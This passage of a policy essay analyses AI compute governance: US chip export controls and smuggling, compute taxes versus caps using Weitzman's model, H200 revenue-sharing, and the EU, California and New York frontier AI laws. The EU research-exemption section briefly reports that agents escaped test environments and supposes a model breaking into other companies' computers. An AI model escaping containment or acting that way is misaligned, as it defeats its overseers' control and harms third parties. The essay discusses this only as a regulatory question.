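Against terrorists, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose tracking AI chips and guarding model weights rather than relying on deterrence. Even the leading advocates of retaliation therefore want to control in advance what such groups can obtain.

### How a chip licence works

American export controls on AI chips are the largest test so far of requiring permission in advance in AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes them. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it, the President must control exports of sensitive goods, and the Commerce Department keeps lists of controlled items and dangerous buyers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

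An exporter checks whether the lists cover the item, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. If they do, it applies for a licence, and BIS decides with other agencies, such as the Defense Department. Congress wants most decisions made within 30 days and forbids application fees. BIS can attach conditions to a licence or revoke it later. It can also notify a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, which is much faster than changing a regulation.

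The policy BIS applies to each kind of sale matters more than the procedure. An applicant will almost always fail under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under case-by-case review.

Anyone who evades the rules faces up to 20 years in prison, or a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and resells them in China for $150 million to $200 million, a markup that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests is possible. The largest civil fine, based on the purchase price, would be $200 million. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted computing power is discovered, so the expected fine is at most $50 million, which cancels the profit only if the servers resell for $150 million. The expected fine is probably smaller, because journalists rather than prosecutors uncovered some of the cases and a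 shell company may have no assets to seize. Prison is the stronger threat, but only for people whom American authorities can arrest, and reselling these chips inside China isn't illegal there.

### The rules since October 2022

The controls have grown since 2022, with several reversals on the way.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
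| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits, and Nvidia designs a weaker chip for China, the H20 |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing and controls some model weights |
| April to July 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20, then relents |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS moves Nvidia's more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review |
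| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips by Chinese companies and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The November rule closes a large gap. A Chinese company that couldn't import chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

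The same rule removed the control on model weights. This is odd from a security point of view, since weights resemble Khan's centrifuge designs much more than chips do. Developers do have commercial reasons to guard their weights.

Congress may soon tighten export controls further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. The other two are the Chip Security Act, which in its original 2025 form would have required chips to report their location, and the Match Act. Together the measures would restrict both chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, with White House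 support, had helped remove a similar measure from the previous year's bill.

### How many chips get through

CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China that year. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power.

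Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the total up for cases nobody had found. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

The two routes agree, which is reassuring, but neither rests on firm data. Two alleged schemes, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power in the list of diversions. The figure for Megaspeed comes from a gap between the chips it imported and those Nvidia could find in its data centres, and the company denies wrongdoing. The detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.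 Lowering it from 80 percent to 10 percent would multiply the diversion estimate by eight.

Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites a finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced only 50 shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. It counted only chips named in the documents and considers its total almost certainly too low.

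In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. His admission confirms that the trade exists but doesn't indicate its size. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

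### What the controls have achieved

Extensive smuggling doesn't show that the controls have failed. Chinese buyers wouldn't pay double for chips that were freely available, so the markup they pay is evidence that the rules make chips scarcer and more expensive.

How much scarcer the export controls made computing power in China depends on what China would have bought without them. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Before the controls, it accounted for a fifth or more of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If Chinese companies had held a fifth of the world's AI computing power, they would have had more than twice as much as they did. This comparison is only a rough guide to the controls' effect, because American companies might have outbid Chinese ones without the controls, and Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20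 chip after Washington allowed them again.

The effect on AI models is even harder to isolate. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and they were still some months behind at the end of the year. Supporters of controls can argue that China would have caught up without them, while critics can answer that seven months is a small lead after four years of restrictions. The estimate is consistent with both views, because nobody has observed how Chinese developers would have done with free access to chips.

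DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, which suggests that export controls slowed at least one leading developer. But published research and distillation narrow the gap between American and Chinese models even when Chinese developers have few chips. If the controls push China to build its own chip industry, they could widen the gap now and shrink it in ten years. The gap between the best models is also a poor measure of how many copies each country can run, which may matter more to an army than a few months' difference in quality.

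China is also adopting prior permission. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website. China would also exempt technology that is already public, in effect accepting that a licence is useless once a model's weights are on the internet.

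### Prior control of information

Requiring a licence to ship a chip, a physical object, raises few questions about free speech, but American courts strongly prefer to punish unlawful speech after publication rather than block it in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

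*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which a judge found the danger great enough to block publication. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Judge Robert Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear annihilation. His reasoning is close to Sunstein's maximin rule.

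The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the case is a weak precedent. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little when others can work out the same secret.

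Lawsuits over encryption software tested whether the state can require an export licence for computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal promptly in court. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, and the government then relaxed the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid. A trial judge had earlier sided with the government against the engineer Philip Karn, who could export a book of encryption code but not a disk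 containing the same code.

These cases leave the status of model weights uncertain. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument or an explanation, so a court might treat them as a machine rather than as speech. But researchers publish them to share their work, as Bernstein did with his program. The AI Diffusion Rule did not raise the question because it exempted weights that a developer had published. A licence for releasing weights would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had clear criteria, a short deadline and quick judicial review.

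### When security covers trade

Courts usually defer to the government on national security, which tempts officials to use the label for other purposes. To prevent this, the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls allows them only after full consideration of their economic impact, and only to the extent necessary. Tariff law shows how broadly officials can apply the label. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) notes that President Trump has used a national-security statute to tax imports of cars, copper and timber.

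Trade aims have also entered chip policy. IFP, a think tank, points out that officials must apply at least a partly economic test before approving a sale to China, because they must check whether it would take chips away from American customers. The January 2026 arrangement for the H200 also gave the government a share of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service doubts that anyone with the legal right to challenge the arrangement would want to, since a chipmaker that won in court might lose its licences.

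Another rule would have extended controls to companies owned by those on the government's blacklist. The United States suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China eased its own controls on rare earths, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. A government that suspends a security rule in a trade deal has in effect accepted the risk in exchange for something else, which weakens any claim that nothing could compensate for the harm. The exchange may still have been sensible, because fighter jets need rare earths and a country can trade one security interest for another. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the United States gave up the rule for security or for economic gain, because the evidence for a security rule is often secret.

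## Whether to tax compute or cap it

A government that has decided to act before harm occurs could tax computing power instead of forbidding the largest training runs, and let developers decide how much to buy. Developers would pay the tax while they still have money, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem that weakens liability. But officials can't be sure how much compute developers will buy under the tax.

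### Weitzman's comparison

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) works out when a regulator should set a price, such as a tax, and when it should set a quantity, such as a cap. If the regulator knew everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because for any cap there is a tax that leads firms to do the same thing. The results differ when the regulator misjudges the cost of compliance. If compliance costs more than expected, firms under a cap must still make the required cuts and bear the extra cost, whereas firms under a tax cut back only until further cuts would cost more than paying the tax. A regulator that sets a tax therefore can't be sure how much firms will cut back.

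For compute, "control" means computing power that developers give up, and its cost is whatever they would have gained by using it. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

*s(C + B) / 2C²*

Here *s* is the variance of the shock to marginal cost, which measures how badly the regulator tends to misjudge the cost of giving up one more unit. *C* is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast that cost rises as firms give up more. *B* is the slope of the marginal benefit of control, which is negative because the first units given up prevent the most harm. A positive result favours the tax and a negative one favours the cap.

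If *s* = 4 and *C* = 1, the regulator's typical error is 2, and under a tax firms will give up about 2 units more or fewer than planned. They give up more when control is cheap and less when it is expensive, which saves 2 on average. But this variation also raises average harm, because giving up 2 units too few adds more harm than giving up 2 too many prevents.

| Slope of marginal benefit (*B*) | Saving from flexibility | Extra harm from the varying amount | Result |
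|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 | 6 | Cap wins by 4 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | Tax wins by 1 |

A cap suits damage that rises steeply past some point. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming, and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. He also imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would be efficient but might attract too few planes.

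### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Suppose that training a model with more than a certain amount of compute would cause a $10 trillion disaster. If officials knew that the threshold was 150 units, they should cap training just below it. But suppose they know only that it lies between 100 and 200 units, with every point equally likely. Each extra unit in that range then adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $100 billion of expected harm. Because each unit adds the same expected harm, *B* is zero, and with the other numbers unchanged, the tax has an advantage of 2.

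This considerably weakens the case for a cap, since nobody knows where the danger point for AI is, or whether there is one. In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice between a tax and a cap, as long as the regulator's errors about harm are unrelated to its errors about cost.

That proviso probably doesn't hold for AI. A discovery that made compute much more valuable to developers, such as a model that could do AI research by itself, would probably also make compute more dangerous. If so, developers under a tax would buy more compute just as it became more dangerous. Weitzman gives a correction for correlated errors. In the example where the tax has an advantage of 1, if the regulator misjudges harm as badly as it misjudges cost, a correlation of only 0.25 between the two errors cancels that advantage.

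A tax also does badly when *C* is small. If the last chip a developer buys is worth almost as much to it as the first, a tax set slightly too low hardly reduces purchases, and one set slightly too high nearly ends them. With *B* at −0.5, lowering *C* from 1 to 0.25 turns the tax's advantage into a disadvantage eight times as large. Nobody has measured *C* for frontier AI, but developers have multiplied their spending on compute for years, which suggests that the value of additional compute falls slowly as they buy more. Weitzman suspected that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, partly because regulators know these slopes poorly.

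Having more firms would improve the tax's performance relative to the cap, because their cost surprises partly cancel out and the firms that can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. Even with *B* at −3, four developers with unrelated costs would be enough to make the tax better than the cap. But the leading developers use similar chips and methods, so a breakthrough at one soon raises the value of compute at the others. If their costs always moved together, the cap would outperform the tax by 4, just as it does with a single firm.

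Chips accumulate over the years, as carbon dioxide does, but an argument economists use to defend carbon taxes applies less well to chips. One year's emissions are a small part of the carbon dioxide in the air, so if firms emit more than planned, little extra damage follows before the government can raise the tax. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's stock of AI computing power has been more than doubling every year, so most of it is less than a year old and one year's mistake matters a great deal. A cap on the size of each training run would restrict how existing chips are used, which a cap on new chips wouldn't do, though a larger stock makes it easier to hide a forbidden run.

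A tax does not stop a buyer who is willing to pay it. A developer that pays for the full expected harm and still wants the compute must value it at more than that harm, but this justifies the purchase only if the developer's gain is also society's gain. A company racing for a market that a rival would otherwise take, or a state seeking power over its neighbours, gains largely at other people's expense. A government that taxes its own military project only moves money between its accounts.

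A cap is also easier to enforce than a tax if it applies only to very large runs. Weitzman noted that a price works poorly when officials can easily check whether a firm has met a standard but can't easily measure how much of the regulated activity it does. Tax collectors would have to meter all taxable computing, while officials enforcing a cap would need to detect only the few runs big enough to break it.

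On balance, these points support a cap on the largest training runs, where a mistake might be irreversible. The usual case for a tax still holds for the general growth of data centres, where a government can correct a badly chosen tax the following year.

### Taxes on compute and tokens

Few of the AI taxes now under discussion have much to do with catastrophe, since their supporters mostly want to help displaced workers or replace lost income tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* says most AI tax proposals lack detail. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, have both proposed taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would accept a 10 percent tax on its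 token use (Fortune, 2026). The economist Simon Johnson comes closer to using a tax as a control, calling a compute tax a sensible lever to consider "in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax probably can't both slow AI a lot and raise a lot of money. A government that comes to depend on the revenue may also hesitate to raise the rate enough to reduce risk. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. The move abroad would be worse for safety than the slower growth, because the same training could go ahead where American officials can't inspect it.

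Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass them by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. They add that the revenue could pay for AI oversight, which governments struggle to fund.

The choice of what to tax matters more for catastrophic risk than for revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concedes that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens, but prefers tokens because the compute needed for a given piece of work keeps changing. It would also welcome a combination of the two. Preferring tokens is reasonable if the goal is to tax work that AI takes over from people. But a token tax, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes it, applies to output sold to users. It would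 miss training runs and any research a developer does with its own unreleased models, and it would give the developer a small reason not to release its best model.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay from June 2026, rejects token taxes as a way to slow progress, along with bans on data centres and six-month pauses in training. It recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for its own research.

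### Caps with liability underneath

The best-known proposal for hard caps is the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at superhuman levels. The appendixes give example limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it, the latter roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Governments would prohibit anything larger until an international agreement raised the cap.

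Below the caps, developers of advanced general systems would face strict liability, and each company involved could have to pay for the whole harm. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary fault-based liability would apply to models at no more than a tenth of the caps, and to AI that is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.

The scheme combines a price with a quantity limit. As a model grows, its developer first faces ordinary negligence law, then has to weigh the full expected damages, and finally reaches a size beyond which training is prohibited at any price. Weitzman left such two-part schemes out of his comparison only to keep it simple. This one makes sense if moderately large models can cause accidents that a company could pay for and the very largest could cause disasters that it couldn't. Its weakness is again where the limit is set. xAI released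 Grok 4 in July 2025, four months after the essay, and Epoch AI estimates that training it had already taken about half the compute the limit allows.

Aguirre's way of counting compute deals with one loophole in ordinary thresholds. If a small model were trained on a larger model's answers, its compute total would include the larger model's training as well as its own. Regulators would need to know where the answers came from, though, and a developer that had collected them secretly would be unlikely to say.

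### Tradable permits

A cap can also create a market price for compute. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes countries agreeing to limit their total production of robots and computing power. Governments would auction tradable permits to companies and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this system as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and predicts that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build.

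The tax and the permit scheme are equivalent in who gets the money, but not in how well they control the total amount of compute. If compute suddenly became more valuable, companies would buy more of it under a tax, while under the permit scheme the price of permits would rise and the total would stay the same.

Permit trading works best when each unit does the same harm whoever uses it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's comparison, finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. A million chips spread over a thousand companies are probably much less dangerous than a million chips in one company's hands, and trading could concentrate them. A permit scheme aimed at preventing catastrophe would therefore need to limit how much compute one developer could use. It should probably also stop companies from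 saving up permits, since they could use several years' worth on one enormous training run.

### Proposals to pace American developers

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded in August with four tentative options for starting in the United States. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

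The simplest option is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A longer-lasting version would require each company to devote at least, say, 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that research, so auditors wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety research. Another option would forbid companies from using a model to automate AI research until about nine months after it finished training.

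In principle, Lifland and colleagues most favor a ceiling on risk itself, as judged by independent assessors, such as 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent, far more than any regulator would accept from a nuclear plant. They admit that such assessments are subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

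All four are quantity rules, but the minimum shares work partly like a tax. They leave a company 5 percent of its compute for building better models, so for each chip it added to that work, it would have to devote 14 more to customers and 5 more to published safety research. This may not be much of a burden, because serving customers is profitable. There is also no limit on total compute, so a company that tripled its chips could triple the number it uses to build better models. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure what models can do and adjust the shares accordingly.

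IFP also responded to the letter in August. IFP would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research in advance and act only if a company crossed one. The government would encourage that company to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. IFP calls this "incentivizing", which could mean a tax, a subsidy or something else. It warns that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases, and for now it recommends only preparatory steps, such as giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

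| Proposal | Price or quantity | Effect if compute becomes more valuable than officials expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on tokens or FLOP | Price | Developers use more and pay more tax |
| Caps with strict liability underneath | Quantity above, price below | The largest runs stay the same size |
| Tradable permits | Quantity | Permits cost more and the total stays the same |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Quantity that works partly as a price | Developers buy more chips, and their research grows too |
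| Nine-month delay before a model may automate research | Quantity | The delay stays the same |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Quantity | Depends on how quickly assessors notice |

### Selling chips to China for a share of the revenue

The United States has already tried charging for sales it had banned as a security risk. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In August it allowed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to resume after both companies agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent charge (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*), but Nvidia's best chips remained off limits.

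Nvidia's Jensen Huang told House committees that Trump first demanded 50 percent of Nvidia's China chip sales, that Huang suggested 15, and that Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang said a 50 percent share would have made it very hard to earn a profit (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*). This bargaining was about what Nvidia could afford, whereas a corrective tax would depend on the harm the chips might do. Weitzman warned in 1974 that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, the prices will be more flexible but may be more open to pressure from special interests.

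The charge never fully replaced the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires the exporter to show, for each H200 sale, that the sale won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive. It probably uses an import tariff because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

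Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the sales as good for the American technology industry. Nvidia warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI as it had in 5G telecommunications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Huang told the committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. Supporters can also argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to help build a Chinese rival to Nvidia.

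Politicians of both parties objected to the 2025 deal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, questioned whether it was legal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the country shouldn't gamble with national security to raise revenue. A critic quoted in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue* argued that if H20 sales were a security risk, the country shouldn't be making them at all. This implies that the government had no reason to charge for sales that posed no risk.

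The dilemma could be avoided by basing the charge on the harm, as Pigou proposed for smoke, since a small enough risk may be worth running for the right price. But this charge came out of a negotiation over profits. It also gives the government an incentive to approve more sales, because each one brings in revenue. An ownership stake in Nvidia, which Trump said in December 2026 that he had considered, would strengthen that incentive.

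Sales were slow to start. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The United States had licensed nearly 580,000 by November, including chips for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. China was holding back because it wants its companies to rely less on American technology, and by August it was deciding on H200 imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

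Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, and several large Chinese companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries much better.

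If all those sales carried the 25 percent charge, the government collected about $600 million. Beijing's import quota held sales down, and the charge probably did little to limit them. Given the markups Chinese buyers may have been paying smugglers, an extra 25 percent would have deterred few of them.

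## How current laws and bills combine prevention and penalties

Legislators have so far mostly avoided taxing or capping compute. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York use training compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. They require those developers to manage and document their own risks, and penalise the ones that don't. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. These laws don't require developers to get a licence to train or release a model, but several bills in the US Congress would.

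| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
| Before release | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework |
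| Who can stop a model | The European Commission | No regulator can refuse a release | No regulator can refuse a release |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue | The Commission enforces the Act; victims need other laws | The attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | The attorney general |

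### The European Union

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold because of its abilities, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. That flexibility is useful because training compute has become only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek's R1, for example, falls below both thresholds.

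A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detailed guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The EU's approach is preventive, and it relies on developers to carry it out. Signatories agree to prepare a report on each model's risks before putting it on the market, but they don't have to wait for the Commission's approval.

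On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power under the Act to evaluate models itself, fine developers, and request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses such a request faces the same maximum fine as for breaking any of its other duties, so the Commission's power to stop a model depends on the size of the fine.

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $60 billion a year, the largest fine would be $1.8 billion. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about 5,600 times as much. The fine would also do little to deter underspending on safety. The trillion-dollar firm in the earlier illustration spent nearly $10 billion a year less than it should have, so it would save money even if it paid the maximum fine every year.

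But the EU fines developers for breaking a rule rather than for causing harm, so it makes more sense to compare the fine with the cost of obeying. If the required tests cost $100 million, a 6 percent chance of paying $1.8 billion is enough to make skipping them unprofitable. The same fine might not be enough to make a developer withdraw a popular model. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover in Europe, leaving that market would cost it $12 billion a year in sales, and a company that cared only about money might refuse and pay the fine. The Commission would then have to keep imposing new fines.

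### Whether the EU's rules reach research

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments, the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the exemption means the Act doesn't cover such testing.

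The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world, but nobody intended the break-ins, and this weakens the argument that the exemption doesn't cover them.

The Commission has better arguments. If the agent in a test runs on a model that is already on sale, the exemption no longer applies to that model. The duty to notify can also arise before release, since a developer often knows during training that a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its first large training run, and the duty to manage systemic risk lasts throughout that life.

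If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules would not cover a model that does damage from inside the company, one of the dangers that led Sastry and colleagues to say that rules on deployment weren't enough. A court may have to decide whether the lawyers are right. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

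People harmed by a model can't sue under the AI Act. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by a defect, even if nobody was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a business that lost sales because an AI agent shut down its supplier would have to rely on national law.

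### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's exemption leaves it unclear whether EU rules cover such use.

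SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. Ziosi (2026) explains this choice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law: acting too soon may entrench bad policies, and acting too late may leave people exposed. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

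New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that went further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed to remove the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. The law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

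Fines this small can do little by themselves, since a developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion takes in $1 million about every nine minutes. The laws probably work more through publicity, whistleblowers and the evidence that published frameworks provide for later lawsuits against developers. They apply before harm occurs but are closer to the information-gathering that Kolt proposed than to licensing.

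SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for many disasters at the bottom of that range, while the start-ups that couldn't pay for even one are exempt from most of the duties. The usual argument for early control, that developers will be unable to pay for the harm they cause, therefore doesn't explain whom the law covers. The law makes more sense as a low-burden way to learn about the few companies whose models might cause much larger disasters.

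### What the White House asks for

The federal government has supervised frontier models mostly without a statute. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that leads towards self-regulation. Londono, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly welcomes this.

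Current practice seems stricter than the document. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a licensing bill now in the Senate would in effect formalise the administration's approach. If so, developers already need something like federal approval to release a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

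Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine in itself. Developers still have reasons to comply, because the government that seeks the commitment also buys their products, investigates them and decides what they may export. But an administration can drop an informal system as easily as it adopted it.

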